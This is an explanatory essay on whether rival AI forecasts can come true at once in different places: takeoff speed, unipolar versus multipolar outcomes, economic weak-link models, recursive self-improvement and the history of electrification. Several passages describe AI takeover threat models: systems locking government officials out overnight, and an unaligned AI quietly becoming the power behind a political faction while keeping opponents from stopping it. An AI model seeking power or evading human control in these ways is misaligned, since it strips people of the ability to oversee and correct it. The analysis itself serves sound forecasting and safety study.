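# Could rival scenarios for AI come true at the same time in different industries and countries?

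## The rival scenarios and three ways they could be combined

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often come in opposing pairs. Some forecasters expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far greater ability within months, while others expect this to take decades. Some think one company or government will end up controlling the most advanced systems, while others expect several rivals of similar strength. Among people who worry that humanity will lose control over AI, some picture a sudden seizure of power and others a slow loss of human influence. A change that comes quickly in one industry or country may come slowly, or never, in another, so both sides of a pair could be right in different places, although public debate usually assumes that one must be wrong. Whether both can be right at once depends on exactly what each side claims.

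### Fast and slow takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability, or from modest effects on the world to far greater effects. Much of the disagreement about its speed arises because some people mean the change in ability and others mean the change in effects.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by a machine's ability. It begins when the machine reaches human-level intelligence and ends when it is superintelligent, meaning far better than people in virtually every field. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that in Bostrom's account, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard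 it is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to climb steeply after "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely. The guide questions this conclusion, and above all the idea that crossover would come soon. Google's staff, for example, search for a couple of minutes a day, so making the company's search engine 10 percent faster would save them about 0.05 percent of their working time, and feedback that weak takes a long time to add up.

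Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He called takeoff slow if world output (everything the world produces in a year) doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be startlingly quick, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for past growth that was faster than a slow takeoff in this sense. It found two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, for which records are much thinner, fell between 10,000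 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

The same course of events can be slow on one of these definitions and fast on the other. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a short forum essay, argues that even if the technology improves without any jump, AI may have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Suppose AI produces 1 of an economy's 100 units of output, and its output quadruples every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output then runs 100, 103, 115, 163, 355. It more than doubles in the last year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI's output grew at the same rate throughout.

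More recent writers often use milestones of ability to mark the start and end of takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the effects of slowing AI development, starts the takeoff period at a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends it at one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, this takes 18 months, which counts as "moderate" in Bostrom's scheme, though many people would call it fast.

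*Capability takeoff* is how quickly AI systems improve, while *impact takeoff* is how quickly their effects grow in a given part of the world. A hospital and an AI laboratory may have access to the same model and still go through very different impact takeoffs, because the hospital needs regulators' approval and has to settle who is liable for mistakes, whereas the laboratory can immediately use the model to work on its own code.

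*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, divides the path from AI capability to social change into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations put it into wide use, and society begins to change measurably. AI can therefore progress quickly in laboratories while society changes slowly. Society can also change quickly while laboratory progress is slow, if firms everywhere quickly adopt modest improvements. Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and economic effect will move together, while those who expect a rapid one think the two could diverge widely.

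Capability can also be uneven, since a system may excel in some fields and struggle in others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a sharp acceleration could widen these gaps.

### One power or many

An outcome is *unipolar* if one actor has decisive control over advanced AI, or gains decisive control by using it, and *multipolar* if several actors hold comparable power. The extreme case of a unipolar world is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine.

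One way a singleton could form is through a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. No AI model is therefore decisive in itself, because the same model could give its owner an overwhelming lead over rivals who are years behind and almost none over rivals who are three weeks behind. Commercial dominance is much weaker than a decisive strategic advantage, since a company that sells nearly all the AI software used by law firms still has to obey the law.

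### Gradual and abrupt loss of control

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea as an alternative to the more familiar *abrupt takeover*, in which AI systems, or a small group using them, suddenly seize control. In the gradual scenario, employers, voters and officials hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and no AI system has to plot against them. Both scenarios can end with people unable to steer their own societies, but in the gradual one there is no single moment when they lose control.

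The definitions don't require a fast takeoff to be unipolar and abrupt, or a slow one to be multipolar and gradual. A slow takeoff could still leave one country far enough ahead to dominate the rest, and a fast one could leave several companies evenly matched if they all learned the same methods at about the same time.

### When two scenarios exclude each other

Two scenarios can both be true unless they make opposite claims about the same variable, place and period. The variable is what is being measured, such as test scores or the number of people in work. The place may be a country, an industry or the whole world.

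Sarma and colleagues give an example for takeoff. A computer scientist predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, by 2030. An economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, because the first prediction is about what AI can do and the second is about its effect on labour. They would contradict each other only if the economist said that no AI system anywhere will be *able* to do most valuable work before 2045.

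Whether an outcome is unipolar or multipolar often depends on which industry or country is being considered. A country's armed forces might get all their AI from one supplier while a dozen suppliers compete to serve its shops. A forecaster who predicted a single dominant supplier and one who predicted open competition could then each point to an industry that fits their prediction. Their predictions contradict each other only if both are about the same industry, or the country's whole market, in the same year.

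Gradual disempowerment and abrupt takeover can both happen to the same government in different periods. Suppose that a government hands over hiring, benefits and most of its planning to AI between 2030 and 2045, and that one night in 2046 the systems lock the remaining officials out. Gradual disempowerment describes the fifteen years, and abrupt takeover describes the night. It would be inconsistent, however, to claim both that humans lost control of this government in small steps with no sudden break and that they lost it overnight.

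The test checks only whether claims are logically consistent. Two consistent claims about different industries may not stay true together for long, because events in one industry change the other. *Coupling* is the degree to which a change in the pattern of progress in one industry or country causes the same change elsewhere. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect rapid diffusion (the spread of a technology among its possible users) argue that very capable systems might overcome the obstacles to their own adoption. If so, progress could be slow in hospitals and fast in laboratories until the laboratories produced something that hospitals could adopt easily. The test cannot rule out this possibility, or the the alternative that the obstacles are laws and physical equipment that even very capable systems cannot remove quickly, in which case the difference could last for decades.

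### Uncertainty, coexistence and sequence

Someone who says that the future will be "a mixture" of fast and slow may mean any of three quite different things.

A mixture of scenarios most often means *uncertainty*. A forecaster who gives slow takeoff a 60 percent chance and fast takeoff 40 percent expects only one of them to happen but does not know which. Similarly, a survey in which half the experts expect a fast takeoff and half a slow one shows what the experts believe, and is not evidence that half the economy will move quickly.

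*Coexistence* is a claim about the world. It means that different *regimes* (lasting patterns of change, such as slow growth or rapid acceleration) hold in different industries or countries at the same time. For example, programming might change drastically while house-building changes little.

In a *sequence*, one scenario follows another. Christiano's slow takeoff can start a sequence, since a four-year doubling may lead to a one-year doubling. If several equal laboratories race until one pulls decisively ahead, the world is multipolar first and unipolar afterwards. The UK government states that its AI scenarios are not mutually exclusive, which by itself could mean that they coexist or that one follows another.

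These meanings are easy to confuse because they can produce the same average. For example, a forecast that AI will eliminate half the jobs in a country's ten largest industries over twenty years could mean that the forecaster thinks losing all the jobs and losing none are equally likely. It could also mean that five industries will lose all their jobs and the other five will lose none. Or it could mean that little will change for ten years, and then all ten industries will shed workers until half the jobs are gone.

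A finance minister would want to know which combination to expect. If five industries survive, their taxes can support people from the others, and they can hire some of those people. If the coin toss goes badly, there is no healthy industry left to tax, so the minister would have to save or insure beforehand. If ten quiet years come first, there is time to prepare, provided that nobody takes the quiet as proof that the danger was never real.

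The meanings can also combine. A forecaster may be confident that some industries will move fast while others lag, but not know which ones.

### Local and global claims

How far rival scenarios can coexist depends largely on how broadly their claims apply. A *local* claim concerns one part of the world, such as employment among translators or the share of Brazilian firms that use AI. It can be true in one place while its opposite is true in another.

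A *global* claim concerns everyone at once. Human extinction is the clearest example, because it leaves nobody alive in any country. A decisive strategic advantage is also global, because it is a lead over *everyone* else. Two actors cannot hold one at the same time, because each would have to be able to impose its will on the other. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe, but only if they are too far apart to affect one another, so two could not exist on the same planet. Even a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

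World output falls in between because it is the sum of local outputs. If an industry with 5 percent of world output grows tenfold in a year and the rest stands still, the total rises by only 45 percent. World output could also double in a year while half the economy did not grow, if the other half tripled. A claim about the total therefore limits what can happen locally but does not determine it. For example, world output could not double in a year if every industry grew slowly.

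A global claim also restricts only the aspect of the world it describes, so scenarios can still differ in other respects. Bostrom points out that a singleton, a world order with a single supreme power, need not be uniform and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Some industries might race ahead while others barely changed, and thousands of firms might compete, but there could be no rival able to overrule that power. Human extinction would rule out more, since it would end human involvement in every industry and country.

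The distinction also matters for safety. Bostrom observes that in a world of many states, a failing state's neighbours may overtake it or intervene in it, its people may emigrate, and better methods may filter in from abroad. Under a bad singleton, the failure would be global, so there would be no successful states left to provide these protections.

People might gradually lose their influence over one company or state while keeping it everywhere else. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would end in a permanent, global loss of influence. That outcome could not coexist with some countries remaining under human control, though it could follow a long period in which some countries kept human control and others did not. A forecaster can also be uncertain whether it will happen.

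## Theory and economic models of fast progress in some fields and slow progress in others

How long some fields could advance quickly while others make no progress depends on what holds the slow ones back. If a field lags only because AI companies haven't worked on it yet, the delay could end as soon as they do. A five-year drug trial, however, could hold up progress even as several generations of AI models are released.

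### Why AI might change industries at different speeds

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, guessed that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Putting AI to work across nearly the whole economy would take more like ten. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, and workers and organisations facing replacement would try to block AI. People would also hesitate to let AI make decisions, even if they had good reason to trust it.

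Davidson expected these obstacles to be much weaker in AI research, where a company gains directly from using its own best model. AI's effect there should therefore keep pace with its capabilities while its effect on everything else falls behind. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* extends the reasoning to unemployment, military power and technological progress. Each could have its own takeoff speed, depending on how much regulations or scarce equipment limit AI in that area. Davidson stressed that all this is one forecaster's guesswork. The ten-year figure also assumes that AI is *aligned*, meaning that it does what people intend.

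The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the people who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first spend some months improving its own software, while physical technology hardly changed, and would then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI's self-improvement also needs automated chip-making and other physical production, so physical technology would speed up earlier and more gradually, though they still expect an unrecognisable world within years.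 Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff, because they think automated science would make research only modestly faster.

Even those who expect the most sudden change therefore expect a period in which software advances much faster than physical technology. They think this period would last only months, whereas the sceptics' view allows it to last indefinitely.

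In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka predicts almost the opposite of what Davidson does. He argues that AI companies are all trying to automate AI research and development (R&D), and neglect other work except where it brings in money. Because they work on automating AI R&D constantly, they leave few easy gains unused, and progress there should be steady. Once they have automated it, they can turn to other jobs with far better tools. Teachers and novelists, for example, would see little change for years before a large and sudden one.

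The two predictions could both hold, because Paleka is writing about how smooth the change will be and Davidson about how long it will take. AI research could change steadily over five years and teaching abruptly in the sixth. They do differ on why teaching would change later. If the cause is neglect, the delay ends when companies start paying attention. If it is resistance from outside, a school might have access to an excellent AI teacher in the sixth year and still be arguing about it ten years later. Paleka's main evidence is that in 2025 the only competent AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) were for programming. That fits the neglect explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, which is that a computer can automatically check whether code works but not whether a lesson does.

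### Baumol's cost disease

Fast progress in some industries may add little to total growth, because spending tends to shift to the industries that do not improve. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Suppose that a factory worker's hourly output doubles and the factory doubles its wages. Barbers cut no more hair per hour than before, but barbershops have to raise pay too, or they will lose their staff to the factory. Haircuts become more expensive compared with factory goods, and since people want about as many haircuts as before, they spend a larger share of their income on them.

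The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, applies this to AI. A big part of the American economy already consists of government or government-subsidised sectors that adopt technology slowly, and their share grows as AI makes everything else more efficient. Bottlenecks slow progress further. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will still depend on how fast the regulator approves them. People can also be the bottleneck in what economists call O-ring production, where a team performs only as well as its worst member. Much of a cleverer model's extra ability would then be wasted whenever it worked with humans.

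Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects it to raise annual growth by only half a percentage point. Over thirty years, that would make output about 16 percent higher than otherwise. Cowen calls the half-point estimate "very much a guess", and the argument does not determine it. Baumol's cost disease explains why total growth might lag far behind progress in the fastest-improving industries, but estimating the gap requires knowing how much the economy depends on the tasks that do not improve.

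### A worked example of weak links

Economists measure how easily one task can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, roughly the percentage change in the relative use of two tasks when their relative price changes by 1 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 0.5. At that value, if the price of one kind of task falls by 10 percent relative to another, people use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other.

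Suppose that 30 percent of an economy's spending goes on tasks that AI makes ten times as productive, and 70 percent on tasks that AI leaves as they were. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output compared with before is

output = 1 / (0.3/x + 0.7/y)

where x is the amount of the improved tasks that gets done, compared with before, and y is the same for the unchanged tasks. If workers and machines stay where they are, x is 10 and y is 1. Output is then 1/(0.03 + 0.7), or 1.37, a rise of 37 percent.

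If workers and machines can move between tasks, most of those doing the improved tasks leave, and the share working there falls from 30 percent to about 12. The economy still produces nearly four times as much from the improved tasks as before, and 26 percent more from the unchanged ones. Total output rises by 58 percent.

If AI makes the improved tasks unlimited, the term 0.3/x disappears. Output rises by 43 percent if workers stay in their current tasks and by 104 percent if they all move to the unchanged tasks. Further progress in the improved tasks cannot raise output beyond that.

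Baumol's cost disease is visible in the same numbers. After the tenfold improvement, with workers free to move, the unchanged tasks take 88 percent of all spending, up from 70. Steady rapid progress in the improved tasks also raises total output by less each year. If those tasks became ten times as productive every year, output would grow by 58 percent in the first year, 19 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. Engineers working on them would still see explosive progress in the third year, even as economists saw growth in total output fading.

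Economists call the unchanged tasks *weak links*. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Coey illustrates this mainly with a paper by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who estimate that AI will make output 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. According to Korinek and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity even lower than 0.5, which would reduce every gain in the example.

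The ceiling exists only if the elasticity is below one. At exactly one, the tenfold improvement would double output, and each further one would double it again. Published estimates lie on both sides of one, so the evidence does not settle whether there is a ceiling.

A ceiling limits how far output can rise, but not necessarily how quickly. If AI made 30 percent of the world's tasks unlimited within a year, and workers could move at once, world output would double in that year. By Christiano's definition, that would be a fast takeoff unless a four-year doubling had come first. In the model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour raises output about fourfold as long as physical equipment and technology stay the same. A fourfold rise in a few years would still be far outside anything in economic history.

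### A boom and a slump in one economy

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the AI company Anthropic's institute published, use the same elasticity to estimate how AI could affect the United States by 2030. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent, and everyone else, such as builders and electricians, whose work AI does not directly affect. Their three scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and how hard it is for displaced workers to find other work. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

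| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
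| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does much of the office work, so firms need fewer office workers. At the same time, demand for building and wiring grows as the economy gets richer, but too few people can do this work, and pay for electricians and builders rises by a third. Displaced office workers cannot easily fill the gap. Korinek and colleagues assume that their search for a job outside their own group is only 4 percent as effective as that of someone who already belongs to that group. Even in this scenario, growth in 2030 is slower than in Christiano's slow takeoff.

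The split persists under different assumptions about how quickly wages adjust, but it takes different forms. If employers could cut wages immediately, cognitive wages would end up 42 percent lower than without AI and other wages 70 percent higher, with hardly any extra unemployment. If wages adjusted very slowly, cognitive wages would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

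Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected. The median answers were that AI would be able to do 44 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, close to the extreme scenario, but that people would use it for only 40 percent of what it could do, as in the substantial scenario. Ordinary Americans therefore seem to expect a faster capability takeoff than impact takeoff. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median rise in output was 8.6 percent.

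Korinek and colleagues assume that AI changes cognitive work but not physical work, then calculate what follows, so their results aren't evidence that AI will affect industries unevenly. They leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. If the model included capable robots, the electrician's wages might fall as well as the office worker's.

The model also leaves out regions. A national average of 18 percent unemployment among cognitive workers could mean 10 percent in one city and 40 percent in another that depends on a few insurance companies. The model gives every worker within a group the same wage and omits differences in firms' ability to adopt AI. Other countries appear only as a possible source of capital, so the model cannot show whether a boom in the United States would spread abroad. It also assumes that the pay gap between the two groups disappears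 once everyone has finished changing jobs, so it gives no independent reason to think the gap would last.

The model also leaves out a feedback loop that bears directly on takeoff, in which better research produces better AI. In the model, AI helps research mainly by making the economy richer, which pays for more research. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Any self-improvement by AI has to be built into the productivity gains that Korinek and colleagues choose at the start.

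### How AI research could accelerate itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and eight colleagues, is about this missing feedback. It starts from *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. Researchers produce these improvements, and past improvements may speed up their work by providing useful tools or slow it down by using up the easy ideas.

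An *elasticity* is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. The growth rate of efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached, so if a 1 percent rise in the level raises yearly improvement by more than 1 percent, the growth rate keeps rising without any extra researchers or computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. If yearly improvement rises by less than 1 percent, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. Economists have found elasticities well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so those industries need ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

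AI adds another loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities at its two steps. Adding it to the direct effect of past improvements gives

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new improvements)

and a self-sustaining acceleration requires a total above one. To take some invented numbers, suppose that the direct effect is 0.4 and the two steps are 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8. AI is speeding research up, but not by enough for the process to keep accelerating. If AI then became a better researcher and the 0.5 rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.04 and progress would feed on itself.

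Even complete automation of AI research therefore need not cause an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them. An acceleration could also be brief, because AI research has weak links too. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and list other possible bottlenecks, including human judgement, data and the computing power needed for experiments.

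### Whether the acceleration would reach the wider economy

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise output in the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the loop in which AI improves AI. AI could therefore get better at AI research faster and faster without speeding up its progress at running a hospital or building a bridge.

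Whether broad capabilities accelerate as well depends on an extra term that the paper calls a *superelasticity*. Suppose that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency currently raises broad capabilities by some amount, the passthrough. The superelasticity is the percentage by which this passthrough changes as efficiency rises by 1 percent. For broad capabilities to accelerate,

total elasticity of the research loop + superelasticity > 1

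If the passthrough stays constant, the superelasticity is zero, and an acceleration in the laboratory carries over to everything else. But suppose the loop has a total elasticity of 1.2 and each 1 percent gain in efficiency reduces the passthrough by 0.3 percent. The superelasticity is then −0.3, and the two add up to 0.9. Because 1.2 is above 1 and 0.9 is below it, algorithms improve faster and faster while the growth of broad capabilities slows. To determine whether economic output accelerates, the model would need a similar term for how well broad capabilities turn into goods and services.

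The passthrough could fall if, for instance, AI surpassed people at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to surpass them at practical work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and expect messier fields to lag. Nobody has measured the superelasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that it is close to zero for AI capabilities in general, because benchmark scores have risen steadily with computing power. That is weak evidence about hospitals and bridges, since benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that are easy to check.

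They also make a rough estimate of whether the loop is strong enough yet. For this they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and rearrange their condition into three factors:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, and the last at 6.5. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points over roughly the same period. That works out to a gain of around 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the 15 percent threshold would have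 required a total gain of more than ninefold.

The inputs are too uncertain to treat the gap between 9 and 15 percent as a comfortable margin. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. The calculation also pairs that gain, which comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, with the index score of a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both numbers describe people's work, which is only part of what goes into research. Correcting for these problems would probably lower the 9 percent figure.

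Other corrections make self-sustaining acceleration more likely. The 9 percent is an average since February 2025, and the current value may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues believe that it is rising, which would fit METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. The 15 percent threshold could also be too high. One of the published estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, and the same 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Because both figures are uncertain, the calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for determining whether AI has passed the threshold.

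### Would the slow fields stay slow?

But if AI research does take off, and within a year or two produces systems far better than any person at every kind of thinking, robotics might not stay hard. In *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that if robots do speed up the economy, it will be because of advances in AI, such as better vision, movement and understanding of instructions. A system that excelled at these, and at designing machines, could remove the weak links that keep growth down. In the worked example, making 30 percent of tasks unlimited could at most double output, while making 90 percent unlimited could raise it to at most a hundred times the original.

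An acceleration that began in a narrow field might spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI system aimed only at doing well on benchmarks could discover how to learn from very few examples while in use. Such a system would no longer need large amounts of data about each new job, and the shortage of that data is one of the main reasons to expect practical fields to lag.

Institutional barriers to AI use could also fall. Davidson suggests that superhuman AI might persuade regulators, without deceiving them, that wider use would cure diseases. AI companies may also keep their best systems for their own research while that research is productive, then release superhuman systems into the whole economy at once. In that case, we could predict almost nothing about the eleventh year from ten years of little change in schools and hospitals.

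AI might gain power even if slow industries never adopt it. Speeding up the world economy means building factories, competing with established firms and replacing millions of workers at a price below their wages. Kokotajlo argues that gaining power could be much easier. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but it might be enough to become the real power behind a political faction. It could do this without conquering anyone, as long as it kept its opponents from stopping it. Davidson similarly expects that if AI is not aligned, its impact could jump when AI systems try to take over, because human decisions about where to use them would no longer hold them back. Refusing to adopt AI would therefore not protect a hospital from the effects of a takeover.

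One argument for uneven progress is that superhuman intelligence does not speed up physical processes. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses to test, but each test took just as long. When each test took one unit of time, as it might in a purely digital field, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units. When each test took 100 units, as in physical experiments, the same agent needed 902. Requiring permission for some steps also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital field, a superintelligent agent went from finishing 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one to 2.8 times as fast.

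Luuk's results follow closely from the assumptions. The gap between the digital and the physical field is about a hundredfold because Luuk made physical tests take a hundred times as long. A superintelligent engineer might run thousands of tests at once, replace some with simulations, or learn more from each. That could help a great deal with batteries, since researchers can test many designs side by side, but it would help less with studying a drug's effects after five years of use, which take five years to observe.

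The slow parts of the economy can also hold back the fast one. AI research needs chips, electricity and money, and some of the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues review suggests that better algorithms help mainly when developers also have more computing power. If so, even brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for someone to build data centres, and AI research could slow towards the pace of construction and planning disputes. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

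An AI company can keep improving its models for a long time while national output hardly grows. Better models bring in revenue or investment, which buys more chips to build the next models. This loop can continue until the company's budget runs out, unless its models first become useful enough in the rest of the economy to refill it.

Anyone who expects the unevenness to be brief has to make several assumptions. The research loop must sustain itself and get past its own bottlenecks. Its gains must make AI better at robotics, medicine and persuasion as well as at writing code. AI must then find ways to shorten testing and construction, and governments must either welcome it or be unable to stop it. Kokotajlo's takeover scenario could happen without several of these steps, because it requires only that AI have the skills to gain power and that an AI system or a group of people be willing to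 use them.

Anyone who expects uneven progress to last has to assume that the economy cannot do without the tasks where progress is slow, and that even AI far beyond human ability would find no good substitute for them. They also have to assume that the laws and habits that keep AI out will survive even when this means giving up enormous benefits. A rule against AI doctors is easy to defend while they are slightly better than human ones, but much harder once AI doctors in the next country are curing cancer. Finally, they have to assume that nobody who controls a fast-moving field will use it to overrule everyone else.

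These assumptions are easier to accept if AI's abilities stay uneven, for example if it is superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at plumbing. If AI surpasses people at everything, including designing and operating robots, it is hard to see what would keep whole industries unchanged for many decades. Even then, the two sides could mean very different things by "brief". Davidson's guesses of about three years for capability and ten for use would leave some industries years behind others. That gap might seem short to an economic historian, but it could last for the rest of a fifty-year-old accountant's career.

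## Historical evidence from electricity, computing and the internet

Some industries adopted earlier technologies faster than others, and some of those gaps later closed. Electricity, computers and the internet are among the best-documented cases, because governments and firms counted motors, machines and users for decades. All three are *general-purpose technologies*, meaning that most industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Their records show how long a technology took to reach different industries and countries, how heavily people used it once it arrived, and how much they gained from it. A country can catch up in how soon it gets new technologies and still fall behind in how heavily it uses them and how much it gains.

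### Electricity in factories

The first commercial power station in the United States opened in New York in September 1882 and at first supplied 59 customers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Factory owners got little out of electricity for the next thirty years. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), at a time when businesses were buying computers in great numbers without becoming noticeably more productive. (A dynamo is an electric generator.)

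A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine that turned long shafts running through the building. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors mostly kept this arrangement. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe the usual compromise, group drive, in which each motor turned one section of shafting to run a group of machines. Often the owner added the motors to the equipment already there.

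Under the later system, unit drive, every machine had its own motor. Factories then needed no heavy overhead shafts, so buildings could be lighter and all on one floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and shut down one department for changes while the others kept working. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judged that getting more output from the same workers and equipment mattered more than the energy saved.

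Redesign was slow because it usually meant building a new factory. An owner whose old plant still worked would have lost money by scrapping it, and electricity from regional utilities did not become cheap until their rates fell during the First World War. In the 1920s an investment boom gave firms the chance to build new factories. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produced it) had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

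David and Wright treat a change in the labour market as a second cause of the surge, largely independent of electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and new laws then kept it from resuming. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work and keep reliable staff.

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already been growing unusually fast. Gains were much less even across the economy, with productivity over the decade rising by 76 percent in manufacturing, 41 percent in mining and 14 percent in farming. A forecaster in 1919 who expected a revolution could have been right about factories, while one who expected modest progress could have been right about farms.

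Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the share of mechanical power that came from electric motors in 15 branches of American manufacturing between 1889 and 1954. They date the electric era from 1894, when the share in the median industry reached about 1 percent, to about 1929, when adoption levelled off. Printing took an early lead. Slower industries later narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the industries stayed in much the same order. The rank correlation between 1889 and 1954 was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order.

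The industries were furthest apart around 1919, midway through the process. Anyone extending the trend of the previous two decades would have predicted wider gaps, but the gaps soon began to narrow. Surveys of AI use taken a few years into its spread could mislead in the same way.

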